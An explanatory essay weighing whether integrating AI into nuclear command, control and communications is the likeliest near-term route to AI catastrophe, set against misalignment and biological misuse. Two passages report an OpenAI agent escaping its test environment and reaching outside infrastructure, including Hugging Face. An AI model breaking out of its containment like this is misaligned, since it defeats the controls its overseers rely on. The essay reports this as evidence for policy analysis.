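# Is integrating AI into nuclear command and control the likeliest near-term path to AI catastrophe?

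## Where AI enters nuclear command and what governments have promised

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders. Nine states have nuclear weapons or probably have them: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Much of the American system dates from the Cold War, and the Pentagon is now replacing its analogue equipment with digital systems. Artificial intelligence is advancing rapidly at the same time, so planners have to decide which parts of the system should use it.

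Specialists disagree about how much danger AI adds to nuclear command. Many people in arms control treat it as an urgent problem, while many AI safety researchers worry more about misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, or about biological misuse, where people use AI to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen. A person can accept that AI could contribute to a nuclear war within a few years, and that such a war would be a catastrophe, and still think another danger is more likely.

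### What "AI" means here

Rule-based automation follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance, such as raising an alert when a heat signal passes a set level. The United States has relied on it since the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence network ran radar data through large computers. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that by the 1970s US warning satellites were automatically picking missile plumes out of background clutter. This history explains why the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) describes automation and AI as having been integral to nuclear operations for decades.

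In machine learning, engineers instead train a model on many examples, from which it extracts statistical patterns that separate, say, a missile launch from sunlight on cloud. The model can pick up patterns nobody thought to specify, but it may fail on inputs unlike its training data, and its operators may struggle to explain why. Large language models are machine-learning systems trained on text. They can summarise intelligence or draft options, but they can also produce false statements in fluent prose. The claim that AI is already in nuclear command is plainly true of rule-based automation but much harder to establish for language models.

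### From sensor to launch order

The American nuclear command chain is the best documented. It begins with early warning, which uses satellites, radars and analysis to detect and assess a possible missile attack. Infrared satellites would probably register the heat of a rising missile first, and radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the flight paths over the polar regions. Conventional software already filters their signals, and machine learning could improve the filtering. Hays reports that the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI algorithms that pick missile trajectories out of cluttered data. Those experiments concern missile defence, so they do not establish that the nuclear warning chain now uses a trained model.

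Certification is one obstacle. The military certifies its current warning satellites through a formal process, with classified rules, to ensure that they perform exactly as intended. According to Hays, it has not yet decided how to certify large mixed fleets of military and commercial satellites, or AI tools that combine their data.

*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes how assessment works. Software compares incoming data with preset thresholds and generates an alert when a heat signature or ballistic trajectory exceeds them. In the United States, two independent sensor systems must detect the threat before an alert goes out, to guard against false alarms like those of the Cold War. Another system merges the feeds and characterises the threat, while decision-support software calculates each weapon's path, likely impact point and time to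 target. Human analysts verify the results. AI could fuse more kinds of data and tell warheads from decoys faster. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the country's nuclear forces, has said it wants AI for data collection and processing, so this use counts as planned.

If the warning appears credible, officers at the Pentagon's command centre connect the president with the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, STRATCOM and others in a series of conferences over secure lines. Participants assess the data in the first conferences, coordinate a response in later ones, and oversee the sending of orders in the last. They use decision-support software, which sorts information, assesses a situation or proposes options while a person decides. Existing tools track the readiness of forces without anyone polling the units, and display options with their consequences.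 Hays's idea of using AI to simulate an adversary's reaction to a possible move, rather like a wargame running in near real time, remains a proposal.

Everyone in the conference is short of time. By Hays's figures, an intercontinental attack may leave 15 to 30 minutes between warning and impact, and a submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic attack only minutes. The time limit matters most under launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. Detection, assessment, discussion, decision and transmission of the order must all fit within the incoming missile's flight time. The case for launching on warning is that missiles in fixed silos are targets, and a leader who waits may lose them. But nobody can disable an intercontinental missile once it has left the silo, so a launch on a false warning would start a nuclear war.

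A leader can wait if the country has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The United States relies mostly on submarines at sea for this. Washington deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fire on warning, after the first detonations or after the whole attack, and Hays writes that its plans contain elements of all three. AI could provide better and earlier warning data, which would give leaders more time for discussion, but commanders could use the extra time to respond faster instead, leaving the leader no more time to deliberate.

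The president chooses a response using a briefcase of pre-planned strike options that a military aide keeps close by. STRATCOM's planners can supplement these with options tailored to the crisis, a function that the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review calls "adaptive nuclear planning". Saltini and colleagues read "adaptive" as a sign that AI tools will continuously generate and reprioritise strike options as intelligence changes. The inference is weak because human planners with ordinary software can also adapt a plan, so AI's role in this step is conjecture for now.

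Next the president proves his identity with codes printed on a card. AI's role here is also conjectural. Hays suggests that it might one day strengthen authentication by spotting anomalies, but warns that software that was corrupted or fed deceptive data would create a new weakness there.

Transmission is more automated. Once a human has decided, pre-programmed software composes an emergency action message, a short encrypted order. It travels by several routes at once, including satellite links and very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. At the receiving end, two people must confirm and act independently, and electronic locks on most weapons need a valid code. AI could reroute messages around jamming or repair a network under cyberattack faster than people can. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) cite NC3 cybersecurity as their example of continuing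 progress, which makes it the best-documented use of newer AI in the chain.

### How far integration has gone

Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it has used AI for analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran.

Saltini and colleagues judged in July 2025 that cutting-edge AI was very likely already being integrated into NC3. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have formed partnerships with American nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. Those laboratories do research and do not run the warning or launch network, so the partnerships are weak evidence that AI is entering that network. Saltini and colleagues also acknowledge in their primer that secrecy forced them to infer much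 of what they wrote about AI. Two months later Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures.

STRATCOM's statements have since grown stronger. In March 2026 its commander said that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission, referring to the analysis of vast data streams (quoted in Daryl Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association, 2026). STRATCOM does much more than pass launch orders, so the remark is compatible with Hays's finding, two months earlier, that the United States had made no explicit decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

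Shanahan, a lieutenant general, is more worried about AI influencing nuclear decisions indirectly, which he considers all but certain. Intelligence sensors, conventional weapons networks and planning tools all supply information for those decisions, and many already use AI or soon will. Federal agencies are also piloting language models. An analyst could use one to draft an assessment, a colleague could draw on that assessment for nuclear advice, and the president might never learn that a model had shaped the advice. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and miss what it does not flag, would make an error harder to catch, though how well human checks work in practice is an empirical question.

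Most American NC3 systems serve both nuclear and conventional missions, so an opponent may be unable to tell which mission a given action concerns. This raises the risk of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more violent because a step affects the opponent in a way nobody intended. AI could also affect the risk of nuclear war without being part of NC3. If it helped a state track submarines and mobile launchers reliably, Shanahan argues, the opponent would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate. That would weaken strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first, in a crisis or otherwise.

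Outside the United States, the public evidence is even thinner. According to Saltini and colleagues, China can adopt current technology quickly because its system is simpler and newer, with less Cold War hardware to work around. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) surveyed China, India and the United States in February 2026 and found that AI enhances Chinese command, intelligence and surveillance functions. But it had to rely on technical, media and industry reports because the governments had not made their positions clear. Nobody outside those governments can say with much confidence which AI tools they have installed.

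### The American position

The United States made its basic promise in 2022, in a joint working paper with Britain and France for that year's review of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The three governments committed to maintaining human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The paper does not mention AI, as Shanahan points out, but the promise covers early warning and decision support as well as the launch order, because both inform a leader's decision. "Involvement" is vague, though, and a government could argue that an analyst watching a screen satisfies it.

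The State Department included the same commitment in its original draft of a Political Declaration on the military use of AI, which it intended many countries to endorse. The final version contains no reference to nuclear weapons.

In section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, the annual defence policy law, Congress stated a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The safeguards listed are the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. The last amounts to a human in the loop, meaning that a person must take a positive action before a system's output has effect. The list does not include early warning or decision support. Because Congress wrote "should" in a policy statement, the section does not ban any particular system.

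Under the Trump administration, the military has kept its language on human control while pushing ahead with AI adoption. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told the Senate that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also said the United States would always keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a presidential decision to start or stop nuclear use. This commitment is as broad as the 2022 promise and explicitly covers AI, but it comes from a commander's testimony, and the administration could change the policy without asking Congress. By March 2026 his successor was describing AI's role at STRATCOM as part of a department-wide drive for an "AI-first" workforce.

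### The Biden–Xi statement

When President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The quotation comes from the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which took note of the affirmation. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a step, consider China's public agreement a valuable first move.

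The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It omits the word "informing", which extended the 2022 promise to the steps leading up to that decision. A state could let AI detect an attack, judge it genuine and recommend a strike, and still honour the Lima wording as long as a person gave the order. The statement is also non-binding and gives neither side a way to verify what the other does. Verification would be hard in any case, because the satellites that count missile silos cannot inspect the software in a command centre.

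It is uncertain whether the pledge still stands as a joint commitment. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that it remained to be seen how current or future administrations would follow through, and in June 2026 Scharre and Depp still cited the 2024 statement itself as the sign of progress. Cotton's testimony shows that the United States held to its side of the pledge after the change of president, at least into 2025, but it is not a renewal by both governments.

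### Other states and the United Nations

At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some public commitment to human control. The United States, Britain and France made the broader commitment in 2022, and China agreed to the narrower one at Lima.

In 2025, six states tried to go further with a General Assembly resolution on AI in NC3. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico drafted it, according to the United Nations library. It was the Assembly's first attempt to address the subject, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight over all NC3 systems, including those that integrate AI. It urged nuclear-weapon states that had not yet done so to publish doctrines affirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It also asked governments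 to work out confidence-building measures in disarmament forums. Resolutions of this kind carry political weight but are not legally binding.

The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations voting record, the nine votes against came from the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that all the nuclear weapons states either opposed the text or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan were among the abstainers.

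The states that voted no rejected an outside demand that covers the whole system and comes with a request to publish how they meet it. Their votes are poor evidence that they want machines to launch missiles. Three of the six nuclear-armed states among them had promised human control three years earlier, and the resolution notes the British and French policy with approval.

The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in 2026. Most of the debate at UN discussions on military AI in Geneva concerned conventional war, but many participants insisted that humans must make decisions on nuclear use, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. On 4 December 2026, at a UN conference, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on every nuclear-armed country to keep its weapons under human control and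 warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, the Associated Press reported in *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

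## The case for treating AI in nuclear command as the most urgent danger

The case for putting nuclear command first starts from the weapons. Researchers still argue about how a misaligned AI system would acquire the means to kill on a large scale, whereas nuclear arsenals already exist and crews stand ready to fire part of them. The argument has four premises:

- The United States and Russia keep hundreds of nuclear missiles ready to launch within minutes.
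- A single error could be enough, because nobody can recall a missile and the country under attack would probably retaliate.
- AI introduces new kinds of error and shortens the time in which people could catch them.
- No superhuman AI is necessary. A flawed image classifier would do, or a language model that slips a false statement into a briefing.

Together these points make a good case for calling the danger urgent, meaning that it is severe and close and that acting now would achieve more than acting later. Specialists who met in Washington in February 2025 concluded that much of the American system was still too old to run AI, and that the government had no agreed way of judging proposals to add it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). Officials could therefore still set limits before anyone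 built the new systems, which is a reason to act early even if the probability of disaster is low.

The four premises don't establish that nuclear command is the likeliest path to AI catastrophe, because they include no estimate of how much AI changes the chance of nuclear war or of how likely the other paths are. Nuclear war is possible without AI, so only the difference AI makes should count. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1 percent without AI in command systems and 1.1 percent with it. AI then adds 0.1 percentage points, which should be compared with the yearly chance of a catastrophe from misalignment or biological misuse. If AI prevented more false alarms than it caused, it could even lower the chance of nuclear war.

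### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other extreme risks, has made this argument for several years. In July 2023 it released a short film, *Artificial Escalation*, in which American, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders have AI throughout their command systems. They remain nominally in charge but lose control of a crisis because events move too fast. The film illustrates the mechanism FLI worries about, but it is fiction and doesn't prove that such a crisis would happen.

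An accompanying op-ed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *‘Artificial Escalation’*, describes "the most realistic" way to lose control of AI as people willingly giving up control while believing they still have it. This comes close to the claim that nuclear command is the likeliest path to catastrophe, but the op-ed is comparing this way of losing control with rogue AI and malicious use. It does not compare how likely nuclear war is with how likely other disasters are.

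*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023), published that November, is FLI's fullest statement of the problem. It describes three dangers inside nuclear command, the first of which is inaccurate information. States have used nuclear weapons in only one war, so a model would have hardly any real data from which to learn what a nuclear crisis looks like. This argument is persuasive for software that predicts an adversary's intentions or recommends a response, but weaker for launch detection, because satellites have recorded decades of missile tests and space launches.

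Chaudhry and Klein also argue that officers would have neither the time nor enough insight into an advanced model to check its output. They think people would be unlikely to contradict a system that reported a launch. For this they cite a BBC News article about trust in machines, which is thin support for such an important step in the argument, although researchers have studied automation bias directly in other settings.

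They call the last danger artificial escalation. One country's AI interprets a troop movement as preparation for an attack and recommends a higher alert. The opponent's AI detects the higher alert and recommends a matching step, which the first system treats as confirmation. Commanders on each side assume that the other is acting at machine speed and feel that they have no time to deliberate. The op-ed compares this with the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms reacting to one another made American share prices plunge. Prices recovered most of the loss within the hour, after an automatic five-second halt in a key futures market. Nuclear commanders would need a comparable pause before launch, because no pause is possible afterwards. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) proposes that nuclear-armed states discuss "firebreaks" of this kind, which would block AI-enabled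 actions that lead towards nuclear use.

A feedback loop like this requires AI on both sides and people who follow its advice. The public record does not show that any two rivals meet both conditions, and wargame studies can test only part of the loop.

FLI has been fairly cautious about probability. Its July 2023 primer, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, calls the risk "likely material on short time horizons" but concedes that nobody can know for sure. This is a much weaker claim than calling it the largest risk, and the primer is a literature review that FLI says does not represent its policy positions. It draws on an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, which sorted uses of AI by their probable effect on stability. The analysis rated most uses as uncertain or destabilising,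 but some seemed stabilising, especially in communications.

By February 2025 the Future of Life Institute was writing about benefits as well. Its *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, written with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, calls AI a "double-edged sword" that could improve threat detection or fail disastrously. The framework grew out of three years of talks among experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. It recommends that officers have a second source to check against any probabilistic AI system that detects threats. It also recommends that engineers physically separate the launch command from warning and decision-support networks, so that a fault or intruder in one cannot reach the other, and that the five governments promise not to use AI to attack one another's command systems.

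One concession in the framework is that a conventional war could turn nuclear no matter how much AI the command systems contain, so not all nuclear risk should be counted as AI risk.

FLI also funded the Washington workshop and a larger roundtable a year later, which the Federation of American Scientists ran. More than 60 people attended the roundtable, and they did not agree on whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous, according to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Their most consistent worry was speed. One panellist pointed out that slowness can calm a crisis by giving diplomats time to talk.

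None of these documents ranks nuclear command above FLI's other concerns. In the framework's preface, FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, makes a judgement about the stakes when he writes that, of the decisions humans must keep, none could be of clearer "existential importance" than control of nuclear weapons. FLI's best-known campaigns have concerned advanced AI in general. A 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and an October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. FLI also has a separate programme on AI and biological weapons. It seems to consider nuclear command one of several urgent problems and to give superintelligence more of its public attention.

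### The Bulletin and the Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists and their allies founded in 1945, sets the Doomsday Clock each year to symbolise how close humanity is to destroying itself. On 27 January 2026 its Science and Security Board moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The setting expresses the board's overall judgement and cannot be converted into a probability.

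In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board worries that AI will flood public debate with false information and make it harder to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It also urges Washington, Moscow and Beijing to discuss guidelines for military AI, "particularly in nuclear command and control systems". People often describe the Bulletin as treating AI as a "multiplier" of nuclear danger. That is a reasonable summary of the board's view, although the main text does not use the word for AI, and its phrase "threat accelerant" refers to the spread of autocracy.

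In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the board warns that heavy dependence on systems whose workings nobody can inspect could be a serious danger, even with a person always involved in the decision. Yet the board's explanation of why nuclear risk rose, in the Bulletin's *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026), mentions military AI only once, as another field in which the great powers compete. *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* attributes the increase to fighting in Ukraine, South Asia and Iran, growing arsenals, and the near-absence of talks between nuclear rivals.

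The same Doomsday Clock statement also warns about AI-designed pathogens. The Bulletin considers AI in nuclear command dangerous and in need of prompt attention, but it has not singled this out as the most likely AI catastrophe.

### False alarms and Perimeter

The best evidence that a single error could matter comes from the Cold War, when warning systems gave several false alarms of attack. On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the American air-defence headquarters in Colorado and at command posts around Washington showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Interceptor aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without him on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

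AI might not have helped much. The exercise data imitated a real attack, so software that checked only whether the pattern looked authentic could well have accepted it. Models for nuclear war largely have to be trained on simulated attacks, so the exercise would have resembled their training data. The missing information was where the data came from, and the remedy was to move testing to a separate site.

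A faulty computer chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. The headquarters in Colorado continually sent messages to other command posts to test the lines. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the failing chip began replacing zeros with twos. Displays showed 2 incoming missiles, then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing without any logic, different command posts saw different things, and the sensors had detected no missiles. Officers called off the alert, and engineers later changed the messages and added error checking.

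This case is more encouraging about AI. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how software could look for unusual sensor readings that indicate broken equipment. Such software might catch an inconsistent missile count, but so would the ordinary error check that engineers had left out in 1980.

In the most famous case, on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported several American missiles on their way. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more missiles, and that he did not trust the new system. Aguirre, in a paper for the Federation's 2025 workshop, uses the episode to argue that people find it hard to decide that a machine is wrong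 and rarely do so, and that AI will make it harder.

A well-trained model might have recognised the reflection if it had seen enough similar ones. But the satellite system had been in service for only about a year, and Petrov relied on an idea of how a sane enemy would begin a nuclear war, which was not in the system's data.

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union deliberately automated part of its nuclear command by building Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, it used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected explosions and found no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. There is no public record of a Perimeter malfunction that nearly caused a war. The danger was limited because the system waited for actual detonations, which are harder to mistake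 than a flash seen from space, and because the officers still had to act. Perimeter may have reduced the pressure to launch on warning, since Soviet leaders could expect retaliation even if they died.

Perimeter matters to the debate about AI because of why the Soviet Union built it. Austin Long, a nuclear strategist at MIT, points out in his paper for the 2026 roundtable that the Soviet Union lacked a clear line of succession and its politicians did not trust the military enough to delegate launch authority. A ruler with the same worries today might be tempted by an AI model of his own decision-making. The danger would then come from a government that wanted less human control, and better warning data would not prevent it.

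Sceptics reply that the false alarms show the safeguards working, because each time people checked the warning against independent information and stood down. Popular accounts of the alarms also exaggerate. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, his superiors could have questioned his report, and Soviet ground radars would have shown no missiles some minutes later. Writers often say that during the 1979 alarm an aide woke President Carter's national security adviser at three in the morning to report 2,200 missiles. That alarm came in mid-morning, so the call, if it happened as told, fits June 1980 better.

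These are good objections to the claim that the world was one man's decision away from destruction, but they offer less reassurance about the overall risk. Even if each of the three alarms had carried a one-in-five chance of war, all three would have passed safely about half the time, so survival alone is weak evidence of how large the risk was. How officers caught the errors is better evidence, and it suggests that the chances were well below one in five. In 1979 and 1980, officers could check separate sensors that did not share the fault, a safeguard that AI must not damage. If a single model combined satellite and radar data into one assessment, a mistake in the model could corrupt both checks, and the officer would mistake that one assessment for agreement between independent sources.

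### Where scholars of strategic stability disagree

Most published opinion is pessimistic. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports a February 2025 search, done with an AI chatbot, that found several hundred works on the subject since 2022. Apart from works by or about the American military and works on arms control, the prevailing view was negative, mainly because of fears about escalation and stability. The survey was rough, and it measured opinion about the danger, not the danger itself.

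Individual scholars hold more mixed views than that suggests. James Johnson, among the more worried, stresses in *AI and the Bomb* (2023) that AI could make inadvertent escalation more likely by speeding up decisions and confusing each side about the other's intentions. Depp and Scharre write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that improper use could have "world-ending effects", but that proper use could lower the risk through better warning and more resilient retaliatory forces. Shanahan notes that many experts who warn about destabilising effects also expect some stabilising ones. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist doubts that AI will make opposing forces easy to find, since states can also use it to deceive.

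The most specific optimistic claim is about early warning. Long compares AI with the existing semi-automated system and judges the additional risk of a false alarm to be "likely modest". He gives no figures, but this is the right comparison because the existing system makes errors too. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, also thinks that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better.

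Greater accuracy would not remove the need for doubt, because real attacks are so rare. A system that examined one ambiguous event a day and wrongly called it an attack once in 10,000 times would raise a false alarm about every 27 years. If a real attack came once in a thousand years, and the system always caught it, fewer than 3 percent of its alarms would be genuine. An officer who knew only that the system was 99.99 percent accurate might wrongly assume that any alarm was almost certainly genuine.

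Decision support inspires less optimism. Long starts with the Black Book, the binder of reference material that helps a president choose a response. Putting the same pages on a tablet changes little, but software could then add links to databases, predict what the president wants to know, and finally recommend courses of action. Long argues that each step probably adds risk, and researchers understand little about how advice from advanced AI affects human judgement. The display can matter too. Jon Wolfsthal, who then directed the Federation's work on global risk, contrasts a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one announcing launch preparations.

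In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that states that fear losing their weapons are more likely than states confident in their second-strike capability to integrate AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. He adds that automation bias may decline as people gain experience with AI. If he is right about which states are more likely to do this, an American commander's promises are weak evidence about the worst case, which would probably involve a more vulnerable arsenal.

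### Fail-safe reviews

Many of those who want urgent action propose a fail-safe review, a comprehensive, independent and regular examination of how well a country guards its nuclear systems against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In February 2026 five security organisations, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative and China's Grandview Institution, urged every nuclear-armed state to strengthen these safeguards. The European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026) warns that AI in attack warning and decision-making could increase the risk of nuclear use. Its signatories include a former head of India's nuclear forces, a former Pakistani army chief and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

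AI makes the reviews harder to carry out. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams argues that older reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Neither assumption is safe for AI. Like Shanahan, she worries about AI in intelligence and targeting tools outside the launch chain, and she wants the reviews to cover those tools.

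The proposal gained more prominent backing in July 2026, when Nobel laureates and other experts met in Rome and at the Vatican. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) calls for fail-safe reviews, longer decision times and a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. It also calls for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI and limits on self-improving AI, but does not compare the likelihood of the dangers.

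In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin writes that reviewers should check whether anyone could corrupt the data or the outputs, who is responsible for each decision, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. He cites a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and reached outside infrastructure. He writes that the incident shows why promises about a model's behaviour are not enough, though it does not show that a language model could break into nuclear command.

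A government can start a review immediately, without negotiating with another country. But the findings would mostly be secret, so a rival would have little way of knowing whether the review was thorough or led to the faults being fixed. Gryazin therefore combines reviews with measures that other countries can observe or take part in, such as crisis hotlines, advance notice of exercises and taking missiles off high alert.

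## The case for ranking misalignment or biological misuse higher

Researchers who put misalignment or biological misuse first generally accept that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but they disagree with the nuclear-first side about how much AI adds to that danger. They expect more harm from AI outside nuclear command. The best-known ranking is in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Much of this ranking follows from Ord's definition of existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

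Other prominent researchers decline to rank these risks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a 2023 statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

### Why safety researchers look elsewhere first

The simplest reason to rank biological misuse higher is that more people have access to the technology. Nine states control nuclear weapons and all want to keep that control, whereas AI models reach millions of people whom no developer can vet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026, found that 33 percent thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of bioweapons development. Another 37 percent expected it to do so within two or three years. Respondents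 agreed that the main danger was easier access for less skilled attackers, but some insisted that producing and spreading a pathogen remains the real obstacle. Those who rank nuclear integration first can argue from this that a terrorist would still have to make a weapon, whereas a government that already has nuclear weapons could cause a catastrophe by mistake.

Misalignment may also become more dangerous as models become more capable. A faulty image classifier in a warning centre can mislead an officer, but it cannot pursue a goal of its own across the internet. The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in July 2026 breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). A leading laboratory failed to contain its model, though the incident was far from a loss of control that kills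 people.

Experts think an AI catastrophe is more likely if capabilities advance quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1 percent if progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid.

But misalignment and nuclear command overlap. *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* (Rautenbach, 2022) lists the alignment problem first among the technical flaws AI could bring into nuclear systems, since engineers struggle to make even ordinary models behave exactly as intended. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that researchers who focus on superintelligence may neglect military uses already under way.

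The two sides' values differ most on how much extinction matters. Even a large nuclear war would probably leave survivors in countries far from the fighting. An engineered pathogen could in principle spread everywhere, and a hostile AI could prevent people from recovering. This greater risk of extinction can outweigh a higher probability of nuclear war for someone who cares above all about extinction, but it should count for much less to someone who wants to prevent tens of millions of deaths in the next decade.

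Safety researchers also point out that treaties, inspectors, military safety offices and a large academic field already address nuclear danger. Yet these institutions are weakening, and their methods suit hardware better than software. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under an earlier treaty measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable instrument can show that an AI model is safe. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke found that research on global catastrophes had paid relatively little attention to military AI, so specialists in each field may have assumed that the other was covering it.

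The field's silence on nuclear command is partly due to the scope of its documents. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, covers general-purpose AI, so a classifier built only to recognise missile launches falls outside it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and lists nuclear and radiological dangers as a subject for further research. Such frameworks govern a company's own models and are mostly used to assess whether a model could help someone do harm. They have no authority over what an air force connects to its radars, and leaving the subject out does not mean judging it unimportant.

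### What the surveys compare

In a 2021 survey, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 75 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included war, misuse and several kinds of misalignment. Respondents disagreed widely and no scenario was a clear favourite, which counts against the idea that safety researchers have always dismissed war.

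A larger survey in 2023 reached 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked for the probability of AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among the 1,321 people who received that wording and replied. The question did not ask how the catastrophe would happen, so the answers don't distinguish misalignment from an AI-assisted war.

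The most detailed recent ranking has a similar weakness. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and companies took no additional measures. Their average estimate was 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and about 17 percent for misalignment.

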